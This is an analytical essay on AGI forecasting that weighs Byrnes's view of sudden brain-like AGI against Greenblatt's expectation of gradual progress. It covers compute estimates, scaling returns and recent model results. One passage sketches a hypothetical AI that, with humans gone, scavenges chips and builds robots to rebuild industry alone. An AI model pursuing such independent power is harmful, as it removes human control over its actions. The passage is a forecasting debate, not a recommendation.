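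Byrnes also conceded in 2024 that a system may need much more memory to learn than to store what it has learned. A learner must track a huge number of possible ideas about the world, most of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Byrnes thinks this matters less than 1% of the time when an AGI is running. But training consists of learning, so the concession is a bigger problem for his claim that one card could train an AGI.

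Jacob Cannell, who has written several essays comparing brains with computers, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory required. Byrnes understands him to mean that compressed information takes more computation to use, so a system cannot be both as compact and as fast as Byrnes wants. Byrnes replied that if the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, but he estimates that it gets about ten times less. That estimate is weak evidence because it treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to about a third of a second of human thought.

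Reading the memory quickly enough is a further problem. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of stored knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. Byrnes points out that people seem to use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment. For example, someone can forget a silly drawing from school until reminded of it, which suggests that their brain was not searching all their memories. The commenter who raised the problem of missing connections thought that a brain-sized network would need 100 of these cards just to run.

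The memory objection makes the literal one-card claim doubtful, but small groups could still afford several cards. Ten H100s have 800 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for Byrnes's revised limit and the commenter's 250 gigabytes, but far too little for 100 terabytes. The computer engineer, who assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion connections, estimated that 960 data-centre chips would be needed, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million. He called that "easily affordable by current AI companies", but few university groups could pay it.

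### What a lifetime of compute costs

Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime amounts to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that this much compute cost about $200,000 in mid-2025. The commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The table applies the 2025 price to the other estimates and uses the same peak speeds as before. It leaves out the cost of memory and failed attempts.

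| Estimate | Training compute | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end, for 20 years | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.4 years | 1 week | $4,000 |
| Byrnes's claim | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 7.6 years | 3 weeks | $13,000 |
| Byrnes's upper bound for the brain, for 20 years | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | 24 years | 10 weeks | $42,000 |
| The commenter's lifetime figure | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 115 years | 11 months | $200,000 |
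| Carlsmith's high end, for 20 years | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,000 years | 200 years | $42 million |

The $200,000 figure assumes that the chips are cheap and used efficiently. It is equivalent to paying about $2.40 an hour for an H100 running at full speed. At 40% of that speed, the run would cost $500,000 at the same hourly rate.

The commenter used the falling price to argue that AGI could arrive within a decade even if language models stall. The argument was that if AGI becomes possible around the time researchers can afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, they can more or less do so now. The commenter thought this and similar reasons could justify a probability of at most about 25% for AGI within ten years, and their own estimate was the 20% mentioned earlier.

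Someone asked why the right comparison was one lifetime rather than the whole of evolution, which had far more data. The first commenter replied that evolution seemed "insanely inefficient" but agreed to give both possibilities some weight. The choice greatly affects the forecast. A child learns with an algorithm that evolution had to discover, so a lifetime's compute is a sensible guess at the compute needed to train a brain-like AGI once someone has the algorithm. It leaves out the compute needed to find the algorithm.

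GPT-4's training used almost 70 times the commenter's lifetime figure. If that figure is right, the largest developers had enough compute to train a brain-like AGI by 2022 but lacked the algorithm. Lower prices help mainly by letting more people look for the algorithm and make more attempts. At $13,000 a run, a group with $1 million could make about 75 full-scale attempts. At $42 million a run, it couldn't afford even one and would have to learn what it could from much smaller models.

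The 20% also covers every kind of new design, including those that build on LLMs. Someone who accepted that figure and assigned half of it to brain-like AGI would give it a 10% chance of arriving within a decade if language models stall.

### The first AGI could need much more than the minimum

Most of these figures are for a mature algorithm, and early versions could need far more computing power. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, three years after the method is widely known, one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much earlier advocate of the view that superintelligence will come suddenly, wouldn't be surprised if AGI could eventually run on a home computer from 1995, but he thinks people might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that.

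Greenblatt expects early versions to need much more compute. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He suggests that an early version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Using the commenter's lifetime figure, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2025 prices. Even using Byrnes's lifetime figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP, it would take as much compute as GPT-4. Large AI companies could afford either amount before anyone had made the algorithm efficient.

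Byrnes disputes this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Researchers do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, so he thinks a start-up or university group could easily be the first to find a much better algorithm. That group might then work towards human level on the hardware it had, rather than look for investors and rewrite the program to run on thousands of chips. He also expects people to make the algorithm efficient while it is still a toy, because they would rather spend a few months speeding it up than wait a year for a result.

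This is a good reason to expect a small group to come up with the idea, but someone else may use it to reach AGI first. If the group publishes its work online, as Byrnes expects, a company with thousands of times as much hardware could scale up a promising version before the inventors finish improving it. Byrnes's answer depends on the results looking unimpressive until AGI is very close, so that no large company tries to scale them up.

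He thinks that if his estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and will make up for it with brute force. The first AGI could then still be brain-like in most respects, but only someone with a very large data centre could train it, which would also favour the large companies.

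## Does the disagreement about the route come down to takeoff speed?

The disagreement about the route comes down only partly to takeoff speed. Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he expects brain-like AGI, so someone who rejects his route has little reason to accept his forecast of the speed. Greenblatt's forecast depends much less on the route. He expects gradual progress from a brain-like system too, and he wrote in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that his views on takeoff depend little on how likely he thinks language models are to reach AGI.

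### Why Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff

Byrnes measures takeoff from the point when brain-like AI first does something "impressive and proto-AGI-ish", such as helping with AI research, opening up a huge new market, or seeming visibly intelligent. LLMs are already well past this point. Until brain-like AI reaches it, he expects the approach to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, a branch of AI that has some enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses but that most people ignore.

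He guesses that going from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most two years for a team of fifteen. By his account, *AI 2027* assigns millions of person-years to the same gap.

Byrnes argues that LLMs become useful early because they can reproduce what people wrote. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, and for most of its development an LLM would do everything better. To get much attention or make much money, it would have to use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Byrnes cannot think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also stop a system from getting that far. Once developers have overcome those obstacles, he thinks, little remains except more training. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make strongly superhuman.

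Developers could improve on a human-level system by making the network larger, running it faster, giving it more curiosity and less interest in status, or letting copies share what they have learned. Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects continuous progress. The objection is that developers could use all these advantages before human level to make up for some other weakness, leaving no easy gains once they got there. Byrnes replies that takeoff would be slow only if the system had a weakness that took a long time to fix. That weakness would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what it would be.

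Byrnes's range is therefore zero to two years, where zero means that a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. Developers could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and one group far in the lead, and would realistically add months rather than years.

None of this requires an AI that improves itself. Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula in 2014:

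rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. *AI 2027* attributes a fast takeoff to enormous optimisation power, because AI systems do the research. Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a million researchers. Byrnes attributes a fast takeoff to low recalcitrance instead, so a few people are enough. He accepts that self-improvement could follow but thinks it would only shorten the last part of an already short period. In his view, by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself, it will be good at everything else too. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has put much more emphasis on self-improvement.

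The interval is short partly because Byrnes measures it from the point when brain-like AI can first do something LLMs can't. As LLMs improve, a rival has to be more capable to reach that point. If brain-like AI arrives in 2045, it might need to be close to superhuman to do so. The claim that little research would remain after that point would then be true almost by definition. The world would still get very little warning, but only if early brain-like systems have to compete with LLMs on their own.

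### Why Greenblatt expects gradual progress on any route

Greenblatt doesn't think they will have to. In his view, a weak version of a technology usually comes before a good one, and people find ways to use the weak version. An early brain-like AI that needed 1,000 lifetimes of compute to match top experts might already beat them at specific tasks. Byrnes asks what the bottleneck would be, and Greenblatt's answer is getting from there to the brain's efficiency. Improving the algorithm would take time, and in the meantime progress might have to wait for companies to build more chips. Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that existing neuroscience papers would supply the missing details as quickly as Byrnes expects, especially before AI can automate AI research.

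He also expects developers to mix the new design with LLMs and human data. Brains don't imitate as much as LLMs do, but he thinks they would probably perform better if someone modified their algorithm and added 10²⁶ FLOP (about five times GPT-4's training compute) of imitation on the best data. Companies would do this because they want early returns, and the new design would then become useful at a lower level of ability.

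Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about Alice, who says "huh?" when she doesn't understand Bob. If a module in her brain made her repeat by reflex whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation, Byrnes would expect it to hinder her understanding. He therefore expects any system that includes this kind of imitation to be no better than an LLM, and his forecast covers only what happens after a system does impressive things that LLMs can't. Greenblatt answered that developers are free to change the brain's algorithm, so the question is whether they can make some use of human data, not whether the original algorithm can use it immediately. Greenblatt's question is more relevant to a forecast, since companies would have good reason to try, but nobody can test the answer without a brain-like algorithm to modify.

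Greenblatt's remaining reason is that he expects success to come first on very large clusters. Another commenter expected the same, even if human-level AI eventually takes only 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which is 20,000 times less than Byrnes claims. This commenter expected memory and continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually, but thought takeoff would probably be somewhat faster under a new paradigm than with LLMs.

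Greenblatt estimates that takeoff will last six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of more like a decade. This overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years. The two forecasters differ more about what the world will look like just before superintelligence. Byrnes's central guess is that nobody will have deployed the new kind of AI by then, and that its developers may still be testing it. Greenblatt expects large, expensive systems to be automating a good deal of AI research first.

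Greenblatt's 3% for a small team suddenly creating superintelligence covers a narrowly defined event:

- The team has less computing power than 32 H100s.
- Its system goes from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks.
- It does so before any larger and better-resourced group creates powerful AI.

The estimate also assumes that other groups don't deliberately hold back for a sustained period, for example because of regulation. Greenblatt says the figure isn't very stable, and that if he were making a forecast, he would give a slightly higher number in deference to people who think the event is more likely.

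Many of the outcomes Byrnes expects fall outside the definition, such as a takeoff that lasted three months or one by a team with 50 H100s. Greenblatt would therefore give a probability much higher than 3% to Byrnes being roughly right about speed. His 10% to 20% for a jump worth at least two years of progress is a more useful comparison, although it includes jumps within language models.

Greenblatt also thinks recent history counts modestly against sudden takeoff. People who expected continuous progress predicted massive investment in AI before superintelligence, while people who expected a sudden takeoff made almost no prediction about it. He treats the investment that followed as about 2-to-1 evidence for the continuous view. Someone who had given sudden takeoff a 50% chance would drop to 33%, and someone at 90% would drop only to 82%. The evidence is weaker still against Byrnes's version,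 in which companies can spend any amount on language models before a different design overtakes them.

### An older debate

People were arguing about takeoff speed long before language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, with each invention helping people to make the next.

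Christiano made an influential case for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In his "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even this is much faster than in any mainstream view, and that resolving the dispute would change fairly little about AI safety work.

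Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous. He said the impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that impact later relative to today.

Greenblatt says that many of Christiano's arguments apply fully to paradigms other than LLMs, and that Byrnes has not answered them convincingly. A recurring example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano felt that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump it had been.

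### How quickly does an AI pass through the human range?

Greenblatt tried to measure the jump using AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. In one training run, the program had a rating of about 2,400 after 15 hours, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human. After 40 hours it had a rating of about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. Its training compute had grown by a factor of:

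40 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.7

He expresses the improvement in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely people differ. On an IQ test, one SD is 15 points. If there are between 100,000 and 1 million serious Go players and their skill follows a bell curve, the program gained about 1.9 SDs. A tenfold increase in compute would then give:

1.9 ÷ log₁₀(2.7) ≈ 4.4 SDs

Greenblatt rounds this to 4 and thinks it is too high. Comparing two points in a single run can make progress look faster than it is, partly because the network's size suits one stage better than another. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a bigger network and seemingly needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. Greenblatt also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, passed through the human range substantially more slowly. He estimates 2 to 4 SDs for Go.

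For AI that has reached the level of top human experts, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 SDs from each tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". He bases this estimate mainly on language models. GPT-4 did about 1 SD better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, though the gain ranged from 0.5 SDs on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus, and he estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The 1.2 SDs are only part of the benefit, since he assumes that each tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies of the AI to run and makes each copy 25% faster.

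The difference between 4 and 1.2 is larger than it looks. Greenblatt places a skilled Go player 2 SDs above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 SDs above it, a gap of 5.5 SDs. Closing it would take:

At 4 SDs per tenfold increase: 10^(5.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 24 times the compute

At 2 SDs: 10^(5.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 560 times

At 1.2 SDs: 10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

Greenblatt's own estimate for Go is 30 to 300 times. He thinks effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 24-fold increase takes about 14 months and a 38,000-fold increase takes almost four years. If AI systems did all the research, he would expect a millionfold increase in the first year. At a steady pace, the 38,000-fold increase would then take about nine months. So a fast takeoff is also possible on his assumptions, but it depends on AIs speeding up the research.

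He has another estimate, which comes from the brain itself. People whose brains are one SD larger than average, about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. It takes about 20 increases of 12% to make a brain ten times as large, so a tenfold increase would bring:

20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs

This assumes that the compute needed to train a brain grows in proportion to its volume. Other assumptions lower the estimate to between 3 and 5 SDs. Age and genes may also affect both brain size and IQ, in which case size itself contributes less. People's brains also vary far too little in size to show what a tenfold increase would do. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, but it raises his overall estimate. He can "easily imagine" returns of 4 to 6 SDs once AI reaches human level, which would take it through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

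Here the route should affect a forecast of takeoff speed, even on Greenblatt's method. If an AI learned as the brain does, returns to brain size might be a better guide to it than GPT-4's exam results. Someone who comes to believe in brain-like AGI should therefore expect a somewhat faster takeoff than before, even if they accept none of Byrnes's arguments about imitation.

Byrnes uses Go differently, comparing LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. The older programs played quite well, and he thinks LLMs are likewise in the human range in many respects. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison would imply that LLMs automate a large part of human work, and that a new paradigm with vast computing resources then overtakes the best humans over a year or two. That scenario is very different from one involving a small group in a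 basement. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect, and another commenter explained one reason. The result of a Go game is always clear and losing does no harm, but in most fields a failed experiment uses up money and time.

### Did the brain need twenty innovations?

One commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm combines about 20 innovations, each useful when it first evolved. If so, developers who found half of them should have something that works, such as an AGI with the abilities of an unskilled worker or one that costs a fortune to run. Finding the other half could take years, which would slow takeoff and be the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't identify.

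Byrnes answered that nothing about evolution contradicts his claim, because the claim covers only a late stage of development. An incomplete algorithm can be useful to an animal without being useful to a company that already has LLMs. A rat's brain serves a rat well, but a program with a rat's abilities would not write better software than an LLM. Byrnes argues that if every part of the algorithm is essential for AGI, a system that lacks some parts will also fail to impress anyone.

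This addresses the point about evolution but not the commenter's main question, which was why most of the work should come before the first impressive result. If 12 of the 20 innovations were enough to do something LLMs can't, 8 would be left to find, and each might be hard. Byrnes's position requires either that impressive results come only with the last one or two innovations, or that the innovations left after the first impressive result be easy.

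Someone else in the thread suggested that getting from rat-level to human-level AI might be easy, because a rat's brain may already contain all the fundamental insights. To get from rats to people, evolution had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, among other things, whereas a researcher "can just change one number" and perhaps buy more graphics cards. If this is right, the first group to match a rat could match a person soon afterwards.

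The jump from apes to humans has long been the usual evidence for a sudden takeoff. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes how human ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees gave rise, in a geologically short time, to people with language, art and science. Christiano disputed this evidence, arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, and that once it began to favour general intelligence, progress was continuous. Humans also outdo chimpanzees by much less at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so on this argument they have less reason to expect such a jump.

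Simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture almost certainly exist, since humans evolved somehow. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* therefore narrowed the question to whether AI researchers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes to AI. They probably wouldn't overlook many in language models, where thousands of people look for anything that helps. Such a change is more likely to go unnoticed in an obscure design that few people work on, which is where Byrnes expects it.

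### Do algorithms improve in many small steps?

Greenblatt's view that an early brain-like AI would be inefficient for some time draws heavily on the example of language models, which took many years of research to reach their present form. Byrnes asked him what that research had changed, and later looked into the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026. The paper describes two schools of thought. According to the first, people who try a method in machine learning soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. According to the second, they find a huge number of improvements over thousands of person-years, which together make the method many times more efficient.

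Byrnes favours the first. He loosely associates it with Christiano, although he and Christiano expect opposite kinds of takeoff. If any new method soon approaches its limit, and the limit of brain-like AI is far beyond human level, then brain-like AI should get there quickly.

His main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations from that period in small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other research that the untested innovations account for less than another factor of 10. Together, these leave a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

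Most algorithmic progress in AI comes from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, according to MIT FutureTech's linkpost *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Another was a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Byrnes concludes that, apart from these, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than 10 times more efficient.

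He checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning for particular hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

On these figures, data made the largest difference, and Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AI to depend on training data in the same way. But the breakdown is a guess chosen to fit the total, and he says he is not remotely an expert and has never trained an LLM.

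One commenter listed many innovations in recent models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, though someone explained in reply that these fell outside the period of the study. Another warned that experiments on small models could badly underestimate improvements that matter more in large ones. Byrnes first estimated the gain in the core algorithm at 3 to 5 times, then raised his estimate to 10 times after such comments.

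MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher rate for a related quantity, the compute needed to match the ability of an earlier model. This compute falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. The forecast for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. If much of this comes from better algorithms rather than better data, language models were still a long way from their limit, and an early brain-like AI might be too.

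The work on scale also supports a conclusion that Byrnes doesn't draw. If the best improvements help only in very large training runs, then progress depends on computing power, as Greenblatt says. One commenter inferred that software improvements alone would run out fairly soon and that takeoff would be slower until companies built more hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the evidence can support arguments for or against an explosion in AI software, depending on other assumptions. The transformer is a fair example of a new design arriving gradually. It was a large improvement on earlier designs, but its advantage grew over years as developers trained bigger models.

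Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be different because researchers could train it cheaply and so run many more experiments. That reason carries little weight for anyone who doubts his claim about a single gaming card. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of LLMs very strong evidence either way.

### Changing one belief at a time

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the route and the speed are separate. Suppose someone gives brain-like AGI a 15% chance of being the route. This person thinks that takeoff has a 10% chance of being sudden if AGI is brain-like and a 2% chance if it isn't. The total chance of a sudden takeoff is:

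(0.15 × 0.10) + (0.85 × 0.02) = 0.032, or 3.2%

The table shows what happens when this person becomes more confident in the route, in a sudden takeoff given that route, or in both. The 2% stays the same throughout.

| | 10% chance of suddenness if brain-like | 80% chance of suddenness if brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of brain-like AGI | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| 80% chance of brain-like AGI | 8.4% | 64.4% |

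Persuading this person about the route alone adds only about 5 percentage points, and about suddenness alone about 10. Persuading them about both adds 61, so most of that increase comes from the combination.

Someone who starts in the other corner, at 64.4%, falls to 13.7% if they lose confidence in the route and to 8.4% if they lose confidence only in suddenness. Giving up either belief would therefore greatly change the figure for a person with views like Byrnes's, while a person with views like Greenblatt's could change their mind about one of them with little effect. This may be why Byrnes presents his forecast of a sudden takeoff as a consequence of expecting a different paradigm, and why Greenblatt mentions the route only in passing.

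Greenblatt's published numbers don't show how likely he thinks a sudden takeoff would be if AGI were brain-like. If he gave brain-like AGI 15% and his 3% covered every kind of sudden takeoff, the chance of a sudden takeoff given brain-like AGI could be at most 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. If he gave brain-like AGI only 3%, that chance could be anything up to 100%. His arguments are more informative than his numbers. He says that a new paradigm would take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range even if it were very different from LLMs.

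The calculation changes one belief and holds the other fixed, but in practice a person's belief about takeoff speed can also affect how plausible the route seems to them. For example, nobody has yet built a brain-like system that does anything impressive. Someone who expects gradual progress will see this as evidence that brain-like AGI isn't close, because weak versions should appear years in advance. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough won't, because they would expect to see no impressive systems yet even if it were close.

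Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people both start by giving a 50% chance to brain-like AGI within ten years. Both then consider the lack of impressive results so far. The gradualist thinks there would be only a 20% chance of seeing nothing by now if brain-like AGI were that close, and the other person thinks there would be a 95% chance. If it is not that close, both are certain they would see nothing. Their new probabilities are:

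Gradualist: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

Believer in sudden breakthroughs: (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

They disagree about the route only because they disagree about speed.

Some facts about the brain would also change beliefs about both the route and takeoff speed. If the brain's intelligence has a single simple core, that core would be easier to find and quicker to perfect. A hybrid and a smooth takeoff would be more likely if the brain has pieces that developers could usefully add to LLMs. Whether such combinations work is probably Byrnes and Greenblatt's most important disagreement, because it affects the route and the speed.

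### Four combinations

People have defended all four combinations of route and speed.

| Route | Fast takeoff | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | *AI 2027*: the world changes within months, once AIs do the research | Greenblatt's more likely case if AGI comes before 2035: six months to a few years |
| Brain-like AGI | Byrnes: zero to two years, probably in a small group | A commenter who prefers the brain's architecture but rejects "foom"; also Greenblatt, if AGI turns out to be brain-like |

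The commenter in the last cell agreed with Byrnes that transformers won't scale to AGI and thought the brain's architecture was clearly better. But the commenter argued that an AI that understands the physical world as animals do needs an enormous number of connections, many of them over long distances, and that current chips are bad at simulating these. The commenter concluded that someone with only a graphics card or two would not do anything dangerous with a new paradigm, and added that some problems, in biology for example, require real experiments no matter how intelligent the AI is. The commenter gave no timescale, so "slower" here means only slower than Byrnes expects.

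Greenblatt appears in both rows because he expects much the same course of events on either route. *AI 2027* and Byrnes share a column for almost opposite reasons, so evidence against one need not count against the other. For instance, if AI research turned out to be very hard to automate, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would be much slower, but the small team of human researchers in Byrnes's scenario could continue as before.

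AI might get smarter quickly without gaining power quickly. One commenter thought logistics was the most important question about takeoff, apart from how quickly AI can get smarter without more compute, because even a superintelligence would at first depend on power stations, chip factories and long supply chains that people run. Byrnes replied with a scenario in which everyone on Earth has died, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-operated robots. He argued that it could scavenge more chips and panels, build more robots, and take as long as it needed to rebuild industry. The commenter, who had assumed the AI would rely on the electric grid, conceded that without that assumption it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Their disagreement would be the same if the AI on the chip were a language model.

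## What does the progress of language models say about the question?

Language models have improved a great deal since Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. Their progress makes it more likely that they will reach AGI themselves, in which case brain-like AGI won't be the first route. But Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how likely brain-like AGI would be to replace language models if they fell short, and the progress gives much less reason to change one's mind about that.

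### What better language models can show

Suppose someone gives language models a 50% chance of reaching AGI and, if they fall short, gives brain-like AGI a 40% chance of getting there first. After a year of impressive results, this person raises the 50% to 80%. The overall chance of brain-like AGI drops by more than half:

Before: 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

After: 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

The 40% hasn't changed. These numbers are made up, but they show how someone could be impressed by every new model and still agree with Byrnes about the successor.

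Good results from language models can affect the 40% indirectly. If language models fall short now, they will already have taken over a lot of programming work, so developers will have more reason to keep them and add whatever is missing. Progress should therefore move some of the remaining probability towards hybrids.

How language models fail matters more. Suppose the same person, still assuming that language models fall short, gives hybrids 30%, brain-like AGI 40% and other new designs 30%. Engineers then discover that models fail at month-long projects mainly because they forget what they learned in the first week, and that better memory fixes most of the problem. If this discovery is three times as likely in a world where hybrids win as in the other two, the odds become 90 to 40 to 30, and brain-like AGI falls to 25%. If better memory made no difference and models still couldn't work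 out anything far from their training data, hybrids would become less likely, and every new learning algorithm would become more likely, including the cortex's.

### Four results since June 2025

Byrnes (2026) says in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that he finds it tricky to turn his view into concrete predictions about future models. Greenblatt's 65% estimate that language models will reach AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035, doesn't imply a particular score on any test either. Still, some results fit one view better than the other.

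**Long tasks.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so its estimates no longer show how fast the best models are improving.

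Greenblatt's view fits this growth well. Byrnes would have guessed less, but he puts the limit further out. He thinks language models are much better at imitating what people do in minutes, or maybe hours, than what they do over days, weeks and months. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the measurements have only just reached the range where he expects trouble. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, the time to get from 16 hours to a 40-hour week, and then to a 170-hour working month, would be:

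Week: log₂(40 ÷ 16) × 4 ≈ 5 months

Month: log₂(170 ÷ 16) × 4 ≈ 14 months

Counting from METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview in March 2026, models would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month in about May 2027. Even that might not do much to settle the question, because a long task can be routine. Translating a large program into another programming language could take someone a month without requiring any new ideas.

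**Unfamiliar games.** ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Byrnes means by figuring things out. It is a successor to Chollet's puzzles made up of small interactive games, and the player has to discover each game's rules and goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest flagship model had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with other software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

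This is the most awkward of the four results for Byrnes. If language models mostly solve problems by already knowing how, we would expect them to improve slowly at games with unfamiliar rules. He could reply that each game is small, so a player never has to spend months building on its own discoveries. The difference between the two scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of the game, a kind of failure that developers can fix without replacing the language model.

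In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof can't show that a result is important.

Both views are compatible with language models being strong at mathematics, since models can learn from a huge number of human proofs and then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes wrote about earlier AI results, mainly one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He says mathematicians can quickly understand such a solution using concepts they already have or can look up in human-written textbooks, and he compares this to learning a stranger's name. By contrast, a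 teenager needs years to get from her first number theory class to the Langlands programme, a very advanced area of mathematics, and her later notes would make no sense to her younger self.

A commenter objected that human discoveries also mostly rearrange familiar ideas around a small new one. Byrnes replied that this is true of a small enough step but not of the whole body of mathematics built over the centuries. He thinks the number of results a model produces matters less than whether it has developed a theory that experts would need years to absorb. The distinction is fair, but hardly any individual mathematician meets that standard.

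Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings are accurate, they are some evidence against Byrnes's view that language models will remain research tools. Greenblatt's 65% includes language models that automate AI research, so he would expect to see roughly this kind of progress along the way.

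Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of research, which seems to favour Byrnes. But even if the work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be only:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

On this simple model, research would go 35% faster, and its pace could not double until Claude led at least half the work. The 26% result bears most directly on their disagreement about language models, but it comes from a company rating its own product.

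### How Byrnes responded to coding agents

In his February 2026 interview with Liron, Byrnes had to explain the sudden success of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run software with little supervision. Liron, a lifelong software engineer, said he rarely looked at his code any more. He paid $200 a month for an agent and would have paid $20,000. Byrnes hadn't installed one, but he believed the reports and used language models for small scripts.

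He warned against generalising from language models' success at programming. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice environments, and they have worked especially hard on code. So much code is also online that almost any new program resembles an existing one. He gave a similar explanation for success at Olympiad mathematics. The problems are supposed to be original, but tens of thousands of them are already public, and they can be solved with a limited number of techniques.

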